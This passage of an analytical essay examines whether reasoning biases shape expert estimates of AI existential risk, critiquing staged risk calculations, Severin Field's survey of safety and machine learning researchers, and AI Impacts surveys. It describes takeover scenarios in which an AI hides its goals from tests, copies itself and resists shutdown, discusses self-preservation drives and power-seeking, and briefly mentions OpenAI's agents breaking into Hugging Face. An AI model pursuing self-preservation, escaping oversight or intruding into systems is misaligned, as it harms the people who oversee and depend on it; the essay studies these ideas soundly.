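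A motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another of the 1983 experiments, students ranked the likelihood of several crimes a suspect might have committed. They ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee higher when the description added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In stories of AI takeover, the system often has a similar motive for attacking its operators, such as stopping them from switching it off. That motive would explain the attack, but a listener still has to ask how likely the system is to have it.

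### Multiplying the stages

Putting a number on each step of a story can help guard against the fallacy. Suppose, for example, that a company trains a system with goals of its own, its tests fail to reveal them, it connects the system to the internet, the system copies itself elsewhere, and nobody manages to shut down the copies. A listener might give each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her confidence in the story should then fall with every step, from 80 per cent to 64, 51, 41 and 33, so she should think the whole story is probably false even though she finds each step likely. Adding that the copies are hiding in a data centre in Iceland would make the story easier to picture but even less likely.

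A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog made a real estimate of this kind in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, confirmed with him what the five stages meant before criticising them.

| What has to happen | Chance, given the rows above | Running total |
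|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AI that could seize power | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to make it safe | 30% | 27% |
| Better methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| People don't notice the danger and ban such systems in time | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog finds even a 2.6 per cent risk appalling, and thinks his readers are much more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. But Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, and Harms thinks multiplying the probabilities has made the risk look too small.

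Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* cites the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump would need to do to become the Republican candidate. Even at 50 per cent each, six stages give a chance of only 1.6 per cent, yet Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later stages should get higher probabilities.

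Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes the same mistake. If ordinary training fails to make an AI system safe, that suggests the problem is hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third figure in the table from 30 to 60 per cent would double the total to 5.2 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that his figures already allow for the earlier failures. They therefore disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

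People also avoid extreme probabilities, and the resulting error grows with the number of stages. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary sceptic, describes a claim that is 90 per cent likely to be true and splits it into 24 parts. Someone who gives each part 95 per cent will get a total of only 29 per cent. To get the right answer, they would have to give each part about 99.6 per cent, which sounds overconfident.

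The sceptic in the dialogue points out that pessimists can make the same mistake. If 24 things must all go right for humanity to survive, and each has a 95 per cent chance, multiplying those chances gives a 71 per cent chance of disaster. But an AI image generator also has to get hands, birds, colours and composition right, and such programs exist. Success at one of these tasks makes success at the others more likely, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent underestimates the chance of getting everything right.

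Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid if each probability takes the earlier stages into account and every stage is necessary. Yudkowsky had ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method but defends working in stages.

### Several routes to catastrophe

The table also covers only one kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise focuses on systems that seek power, and notes other reasons to worry about AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which damage from smaller events builds up until society can't recover. Harms adds that people could use an obedient system to commit an atrocity.

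If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability of the first route, p₂ of the second, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from misuse at 8 per cent. Combining this with his 2.6 per cent for misaligned AI gives 10.4 per cent. If someone also thought there was a 5 per cent chance that humanity would lose power gradually, the total would be 14.9 per cent. A person can therefore find every particular story unlikely and still have good reason to worry.

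The routes may not be independent. The same reckless company might cause both a takeover and a misuse disaster, in which case the second route adds less to the total. However they are related, the total for Bentham's Bulldog's two routes must be between 8 per cent, the larger of the two, and 10.6 per cent, their sum. Preventing one kind of disaster can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted organisations, which could reduce misuse but concentrate power.

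*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many routes to an outcome can exaggerate its risk, just as listing many stages can understate it. Twenty independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a combined chance of 64 per cent, while twenty with a 0.5 per cent chance each give less than 10 per cent. Few people can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 0.5 per cent one when judging something that has never happened.

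Tversky and Kahneman's research supports both sceptics and pessimists about AI risk. They say that thinking in scenarios leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan with several likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that a careful plan will fail in one of many unlikely ways. A sceptic sees AI takeover as the plan with many chances to fail, while a pessimist sees safe AI development that way. Either could be making the error, but the research doesn't show which of them has described the situation correctly.

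### Vivid dangers

Judging by availability, or how easily examples come to mind, can cause similar errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The typical estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word in the first category is also in the second. People can think of words ending in "ing" more easily than words that fit the other pattern.

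A safety researcher who regularly reads about deceptive AI systems will have many examples in mind when she estimates the risk. She may remember how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but not the many tests in which nothing happened. The attack is evidence, but to judge how much it should worry her, she would need to know how many similar tests ended without incident. A machine learning researcher who mostly fixes crashed programs has different memories, which could lead her to underestimate the risk.

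Writers on AI risk sometimes use vivid stories deliberately. Bentham's Bulldog complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offered parables, such as a comparison between training an AI system and human evolution, where it needed arguments. Harms replied that the book contains simple arguments too, and that stories help readers new to the subject. Both could be right, since a story that helps someone understand an argument may also make its conclusion seem more likely than the argument alone would.

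It isn't known whether vividness raises AI researchers' estimates overall, since the danger's link with films may also lead some of them to dismiss it.

### Agreement among worried people

Many safety researchers know each other, read the same writers and move between the same few organisations. People in such a community may become more worried because their friends are, and someone who doubts that the risk is so high may keep quiet to avoid seeming careless about everyone's lives.

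Some evidence suggests that specialists in catastrophic risk share social circles. In a 2022 tournament on these risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has promoted much of the work on AI safety, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. But the specialists studied several dangers, not only AI, and attending a meetup doesn't show that someone copied an opinion there. People who were already worried may have gone to meet others who shared their concern.

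In a comment on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reader describes something closer to conformity, saying that people on LessWrong too often adopted the term "multiple-stage fallacy" without studying what the mistake was. If so, some of them may have rejected sound calculations because a respected member had criticized the method. This is one reader's impression, and people in any field can adopt a term without understanding it.

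Harms discourages deference. He says that a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading their book is probably making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from a single book. People who worry about AI also disagree a good deal. Bentham's Bulldog urges his readers to consider working on AI safety, but his risk estimates are far below those of Yudkowsky and Soares. Conformity could still affect smaller groups, such as the staff of one organisation, without producing agreement across the field.

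### Who benefits from being worried?

Critics sometimes point out that safety researchers' salaries and status depend on AI being dangerous. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent a catastrophe would find it hard to decide that it was never likely. She might lose her job and her sense that her work was important.

The same argument applies to people who build AI. An engineer may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted his company's products, and he might not want to believe that he is helping to create something that could kill his family. Academics who study the harm AI already does compete for funding and attention with those who study extinction. Few experts would be left to consult if we dismissed everyone with an interest in the answer.

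If safety researchers have an interest in calling AI dangerous and engineers have an interest in calling it safe, a listener has a reason to ignore both, but not to believe the opposite of what either says. Suppose she starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the risk, and thinks a safety researcher would call AI dangerous 95 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate only to 10.5 per cent. If she thinks an engineer is just as biased in the other direction, hearing him say that AI is safe should lower her estimate from 10 per cent to 9.5.

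People can also cite AI companies' profits to argue either that the companies play down danger to avoid regulation or that they exaggerate it to make their products seem powerful. Because the profit motive could explain either kind of statement, it isn't good evidence about why a company made one of them.

Statements against the speaker's interest are more informative. Hinton and Bengio built their reputations on machine learning, so career interest doesn't easily explain why they warn about it, although they may enjoy the attention. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible would be persuasive for the same reason. Listeners would still have to examine the argument, because sincere people can be wrong.

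### A review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that much of the field rests on speculation. In September 2024 they searched the Scopus and Web of Science databases for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 188 distinct results and kept 81 after screening the abstracts and then the full papers. At least two of them read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and what it said about social and economic conditions.

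According to the review, many papers treat AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable proportion describe dangerous systems as conscious, sentient or autonomous. Probability calculations are "very widespread", and Bareis and colleagues think these make speculation look objective. They also criticise stories in which superintelligence appears suddenly, because these suggest that humanity has little time to act. Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argues that progress will run into physical limits and resource shortages.

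Bareis and colleagues end their review with an "AI X-risk heuristic", where "X-risk" means existential risk. The heuristic is a list of questions for readers to ask about a paper, such as whether it defines AGI clearly, uses dramatic language or comes from people with a financial interest in the subject. It is not a mental shortcut that they found in researchers.

These are sensible questions, and some of the findings could be signs of a shortcut. A paper that ignores chip shortages leaves out a stage at which its scenario could fail, so its estimate may be too high. Ignoring politics could have the opposite effect, because it may leave out competition between companies, which could make a catastrophe more likely. The probabilities aren't all high, either. One paper that the review criticises for its calculations suggests that a type of AI system built on language models could reduce the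 risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment to about 0.05 per cent.

Other criticisms are disagreements about the subject itself. Bareis and colleagues object that many papers assume a machine could become conscious if its performance improved enough. Philosophers have debated this assumption for decades, so someone who accepts it need not be using a shortcut. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on it, because a system could seek power without being conscious. Critics who call the scenarios "wishful worries" likewise claim that they are implausible without showing how their proponents came to believe them.

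The review can't show how common a shortcut is, because it describes its findings with words like "many" and "few" instead of counting papers. It also has no comparison group, such as papers that dismiss AI risk or papers about the risks of another technology, which might also use dramatic language and leave out economics. It doesn't separate safety researchers from other authors. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some of the scholarship, and much of the debate takes place in blogs and books outside the search.

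### Comparing the two groups

No known experiment has tested whether safety researchers are more prone to these shortcuts than machine learning researchers. Both groups usually know a good deal of statistics, so they might do as well as Tversky and Kahneman's graduate students when a comparison is obvious, but as badly as the doctoral students when it isn't.

Safety researchers have had plenty of warnings about detailed stories. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky cautioned readers against futurists who produce long and plausible histories of the future, and in *Conjunction Fallacy* he asked them to count how many details their favourite futurist adds. But he also thought learning to correct the error when comparing two versions directly was only a "band-aid". Someone who has read both essays may still be persuaded by a long scenario with no shorter version to compare it with.

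An experimenter could repeat the Poland test with machine learning and safety researchers. Some in each group would estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and others the chance that it does so through a particular series of events. If the second set gave higher estimates, they might be committing the fallacy, or the story might have reminded them of a real danger. To find out which, the experimenter could give a third set the same story with a few added details, such as the data centre in Iceland, that make it more vivid but add no new route to catastrophe. If those details raised the estimates further, and did so more among safety researchers, that would be direct evidence that safety researchers are more easily swayed by a good story.

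## The survey that put the same statements to both groups

Nobody seems to have tried that experiment on AI researchers, but Field asked machine learning and safety researchers to rate the same nine statements about AI. Someone using one of the four shortcuts might well agree with some of them, such as that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The two groups gave very different answers, but the safety researchers' averages appear to come from only seven people.

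### Who took part, and what they rated

Severin Field ran the survey during ERA:AI, a summer fellowship in Cambridge, and published the results in January 2025. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10 per cent. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from ERA:AI, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

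Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. With such a low response rate, even a small difference in people's willingness to respond could skew the results. For example, if half of the people he emailed thought that AI risks were overstated, and 8 per cent of them replied compared with 12 per cent of everyone else, only 40 per cent of the respondents would hold that view.

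The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced capabilities. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This definition is demanding, so a researcher could think AGI is far off and still worry about a weaker system that is only as good as an average scientist.

Field drew his statements from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. He used Anthropic's Claude to extract the main objections and replies, then turned the nine most important into short claims. He labelled each claim as a matter of priorities, a technical matter or something else, following Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which sorts objections to AI risk into six categories. The labels describe what an objection is about, not how someone came to hold it. Participants rated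 their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once before reading a short passage and once after. The table gives the average first ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
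| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The academics and industry professionals are mostly machine learning researchers and engineers, and their answers to the first four statements are much closer to each other than to the safety researchers' answers. Those four statements are also the most useful as proxy items.

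### Which shortcut might each answer reflect?

A researcher with linear intuition would probably agree that AGI is too far away to worry about, because she would expect slow progress, and so would someone who expects things to stay as they are. But the statement combines a forecast with an opinion about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might reject it because they think the world needs all that time to prepare, while someone who expects AGI in 2035 might accept it because they think nobody can do useful work on the problem yet.

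Linear intuition could also lead a researcher to doubt that existing methods can produce AGI, because she expects them to improve too slowly. A more obvious explanation is that she thinks they lack something important. One participant wrote that neural techniques, including language models, could never produce AGI, which is a claim about the methods rather than their rate of improvement. The survey statement also doesn't specify a date, so someone who rejects it may still expect a better method next year. A safety researcher who accepts it may have reached that view by extending a curve, which is also a heuristic.

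The absurdity heuristic might make someone agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but their answer also depends on whose statements they have in mind. A researcher who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or most safety researchers, could reasonably think that Yudkowsky overstates the risk. If the machine learning researchers were thinking of newspaper headlines and the safety researchers were thinking of technical papers, the two groups could answer differently while agreeing about the danger.

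Status quo bias might explain why someone believes that people can always turn off an AI system, since they can turn off nearly all the systems they use today. This would resemble the mistake Bensinger describes of treating future systems as if they were AlphaGo. Field compares the divide in his survey to a distinction that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, draws between an engineering approach to AI safety and a philosophical one. According to Steinhardt, engineers start from problems in existing systems and are "anchored on current state-of-the-art systems", while philosophers consider the limit of very advanced ones. An engineer might therefore start from existing systems because that is how her field has learned what works. The wording also matters, because a safety researcher who thinks people could switch off a dangerous system nine times out of ten should still reject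 a statement containing the word "always".

None of the nine statements measures institutional trust, meaning trust that companies, governments or the scientific community will manage AI's dangers. Someone who thinks "we" can turn off a badly behaved system may be relying on a competent company to do it, or may only mean that computers have power switches. One participant did express distrust of companies, volunteering that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", but this is only one person's comment.

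The answers also suggest that some people interpreted the statements in unexpected ways. Across all participants, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, while 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19 per cent agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or they may have found each statement reasonable without comparing it with the other. The reader of Bensinger's post might expect the latter of people who have never seriously considered extinction. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

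### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field found that the answers tended to cluster in two patterns. In the "controllable tool" pattern, people think AI systems will have no goals of their own, that users can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. In the "uncontrollable agent" pattern, people expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field says these people see future AI as more like a species than a tool.

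Participants' views on when to build AGI fit this description. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated the statement 1.8. But three quarters of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", the rest wanted it soon, and none wanted it never to be built.

People could fall into either pattern without using a shortcut. Someone who believes that AI systems will have no goals can reasonably think that they won't resist being turned off and that the risk is overstated. Her three answers then come from one belief, and the survey doesn't show how she formed it. She may have assumed that future software will be like present software, or she may have a considered view about what training can produce. One participant argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have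 no motivations or objectives of their own.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on the economic consequences of advanced AI, says that Field identified "two polarized camps" among AI experts. This goes further than his data. His diagram links two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0.25, a straight-line relationship with one answer accounts for about 6 per cent (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other, so many people could combine a "tool" answer to one statement with an "agent" answer to another.

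The spread of the answers doesn't suggest extreme polarisation either. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average, was between 1.03 and 1.32 for the nine statements. It would have been about 2 if half the participants had strongly agreed with a statement and the other half had strongly disagreed. An even split between mild agreement and mild disagreement would give a standard deviation of 1, so participants may have formed two milder camps, but they may also have held a continuous range of opinions, with many near the middle.

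*The Economics of p(doom)* also cites the survey as showing that exposure to safety arguments partly explains why experts' estimates of P(doom) differ. Field's title includes the term, but he reports no such estimates from his participants. He reports how much they agreed with statements, which is a rougher guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### What seven people can show

Field's paper is unclear about how many safety researchers took part. One chart gives their number as ten, but shows a quarter of them choosing one answer and three quarters another, which is impossible with ten people but would fit eight. In another chart, safety researchers make up 9.3 per cent of the people who gave their occupation. The percentages in that chart fit a total of 86 people, which would also mean eight safety researchers.

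The averages in the table suggest an even smaller number of safety researchers, probably seven. Each participant gave a whole-number rating, so the average for seven people must be a multiple of one seventh, and all nine of the safety researchers' averages are. For example, seven ratings that add up to 13 average 1.86, while eight, nine or ten ratings can't produce that figure. Fourteen ratings could, but Field's labels rule out a group that large. The same method suggests that about 14 industry professionals and 55 academics rated the statements.

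Because there were only seven safety researchers, each answer has a large effect on their average. If one of them had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. The same change by one academic would have raised the academics' average by only 0.07.

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of how precise the comparison is. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the gap between two averages is

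gap ± 2 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Academics' average for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.70 points higher than safety researchers'. Field gives a standard deviation of 1.19 for all participants together. With groups of 7 and 55, the interval is 1.70 ± 0.96, or from about 0.7 to 2.7. The gap between the two groups as a whole could therefore be less than one point or more than two and a half, although it is unlikely to be zero.

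This calculation assumes that the ratings were equally spread out in both groups, that their averages follow a bell curve, and that the participants were independent random samples of the two groups. The last assumption is clearly wrong. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, where people with similar views may have applied, read the same material and discussed it together. Seven people who think alike provide less information than seven strangers. If r is the correlation between the ratings of any two of them, n people are worth only

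n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the seven would count as 1.75 people. The interval would then run from about −0.1 to 3.5, which includes the possibility of no difference at all. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it would not have to be extreme to make the result inconclusive.

Safety researchers in general very likely worry more than other researchers, since worry is a common reason to join the field. The survey is much less informative about how large the gap is and which beliefs account for it. For example, the statement about self-preservation is the closest to instrumental convergence, the idea behind much of the case for AI risk, yet safety researchers rated it only 0.36 points higher than academics did. The first calculation gives an interval from about −0.5 to 1.2 for that gap, so the two groups might not differ, or safety researchers might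 be much more convinced. If the groups do agree about self-preservation, they may disagree more about whether people could control a system that wanted to survive. A sample of seven people, most of them from a single fellowship, can only suggest that possibility.

### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field asked participants to rate how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". He concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, some machine learning researchers may be using a mental shortcut to judge AI risk because they have never come across the full argument.

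| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI as it becomes more capable than humans | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: different goals leading to the same sub-goals | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI doing what a wiser humanity would want | 77% | 8% |

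At least 37 per cent of the experts, and probably more, had heard of instrumental convergence. Of all the experts, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, another 16 per cent or so knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 per cent had heard the term. Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one per cent of participants expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent expected this while knowing little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence". Experts are also unfamiliar with many terms in machine learning. For example, 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, which model variables that depend on their neighbours.

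The link between familiarity and concern is weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. For the alignment problem, the most basic of the four ideas, the correlation was −0.10, which corresponds to 1 per cent. Field also published correlations between familiarity with three of the ideas and the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These ranged from −0.06 to 0.09, so there was almost no relationship.

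Knowledge of machine learning may matter as well. According to Field, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts. He attributes this to their interest in future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones. Alternatively, people who know the mathematics of machine learning may see more obstacles to AGI, and they might also be more attached to methods they have spent years learning.

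The correlation of −0.23 could even come mostly from the presence of safety researchers in the sample. They know the vocabulary because it is part of their job, and few of them think the risks are overstated. Even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion within any group, combining the groups would produce a correlation of

−p × (1 − p) × a × b

Here p is the proportion of safety researchers, and a and b are the gaps in opinion and familiarity between them and everyone else, in standard deviations. Safety researchers were about one twelfth of the people who rated the statements. The gap in opinion was about 1.7 points, or 1.43 standard deviations. If the gap in familiarity was two standard deviations, which is a guess, the result would be −0.22, which is almost the whole correlation.

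Another of Field's comparisons depends on the answers of a few people. Only 15 per cent of the participants who knew about scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But fewer than a quarter of the participants knew about it, so the 15 per cent is probably three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 means that their ratings added up to 9, and a single 4 or 5 would have brought the total to at least 10. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20 per cent, which would still leave a gap of nearly 20 points.

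Field could check this by calculating the correlations for only the academics and industry professionals. If familiarity still correlated with concern, people's choice of job could not be the whole explanation. But people might still read more about safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried because of what they read.

People who understand an argument thoroughly can still doubt it. Thorstad knows the case for instrumental convergence in detail and rejects the conclusion that others draw from it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* models instrumental convergence mathematically and concludes that the idea has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's final goals, an observer can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. The idea is more informative, according to the paper, about agents with a good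 chance of gaining near-absolute power, so two experts who have read it could still disagree about whether any AI system will ever have such a chance.

### Objections in the participants' own words

Field also published some of the free-text answers. Some participants criticised the passages they had read for extrapolating trends, apparently referring to *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts rapid progress. One participant compared its reasoning to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom they accused of assuming that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a human.

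Another complained that the writer had extrapolated "naively from a graph", and joked that if trends could predict the future, the participant would be rich from the stock market. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the participant pointed out that this trend would eventually require transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which current theories of physics stop working.

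These participants don't seem to have made the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured. Someone who says that Moore's law would lead to impossibly small transistors understands exponential growth well, and is using its extreme results as a reason to think it must stop. If this person also thought AGI was too far away, a survey that recorded only that view might have led a reader to suspect linear intuition.

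However, the objection leaves open when the growth will stop. If transistor parts are about ten nanometres wide and halve in width every four years, they would take about 350 years to reach the Planck length. They would reach the width of an atom in a little over twenty years, so the limit that matters is much closer than the Planck length. Anyone who uses a physical limit to argue that AGI is distant needs to identify the relevant limit for AI and explain why systems will reach it before they become dangerous.

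Other answers mention the features that the absurdity heuristic would rely on. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but in the same sentence complained about a lack of evidence, so the dramatic style may not have been the main problem. A third thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible.

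Participants also disagreed about what the danger is. One thought people were wrong to expect catastrophe from rogue AI, when it would more likely come from slow damage such as fake news, rising inequality and conflicts involving autonomous weapons. That person might agree that people can turn AIs off and still be very worried. Field doesn't give each commenter's occupation, so we can't tell from these comments whether machine learning researchers raise such objections more often than safety researchers.

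## Surveys of machine learning researchers and of safety researchers taken separately

Field's seven safety researchers are too few to show how much the two groups differ. Larger surveys each covered only one group and used their own questions. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

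The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals, and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

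Participants estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent because some people gave much larger numbers. AI Impacts also asked some participants two slightly different versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

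The median had been 5 per cent in October 2023, so it doubled in 14 months, but opinion may have moved much less than that, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 49 people in a hundred say 10 per cent or more and the others say 5, the median is 5, but it becomes 10 if two people change their answers from 5 to 10. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent of participants in the 2023 round, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

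In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), participants gave probabilities for five outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for that outcome was 5 per cent. Some participants might have had a lesser disaster in mind, so in 2022 AI Impacts added two questions that named extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports medians of 5 and 10 per cent for these questions, so most people had probably understood "extremely bad" in roughly that sense.

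In 2023, 68 per cent of surveyed researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks in two ways when machines will overtake people. Some participants forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines will be able to do so for every occupation. Both groups are asked to consider only what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last come from Portfolio.

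| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The two groups' forecasts are inconsistent, although no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were inconsistent in the same way when some judged the probability of a diplomatic break and others judged the probability of an invasion of Poland followed by a break.

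Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, they say, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question affected the answers. They also note that the questionnaires differed in other ways. Only people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

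That last step might explain much of the difference between the two dates. Someone who has just decided that machines will struggle to replace, say, midwives has a hard case in mind when she estimates the date for all occupations. Someone who reads "every task" may think of typical tasks, such as translating a letter, and forget the hardest ones. This would be an availability effect. Status quo bias is another possibility, since the word "occupation" may bring to mind hospitals, shops and courtrooms as they are today, which people may find hard to imagine without staff. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by leaving out the preliminary questions for half the participants. Even then, it wouldn't know which date was better, because thinking about midwives might remind people of a real obstacle.

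The answer format also affects forecasts. In 2023, half of the participants gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50 per cent point for AI being able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second, although a person with a settled forecast could describe the same curve in either format.

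The general forecast also moved more than the specific ones. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 individual tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers may have revised their general impression of AI without working out what it implied for individual tasks. However, they already expected AI to do most of these tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move.

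The year 2042 also comes from a combined curve rather than from the typical researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose half the researchers were certain that machines would manage every task by 2035, and the other half were certain it wouldn't happen before 2100. The average curve would stay at 50 per cent from 2035 to 2100, so a slight change of method could move the headline date by decades.

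### Who replied

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI had never opened the survey. If worried researchers were k times as likely to reply as the rest, then

true odds of being worried = odds among those who replied ÷ k

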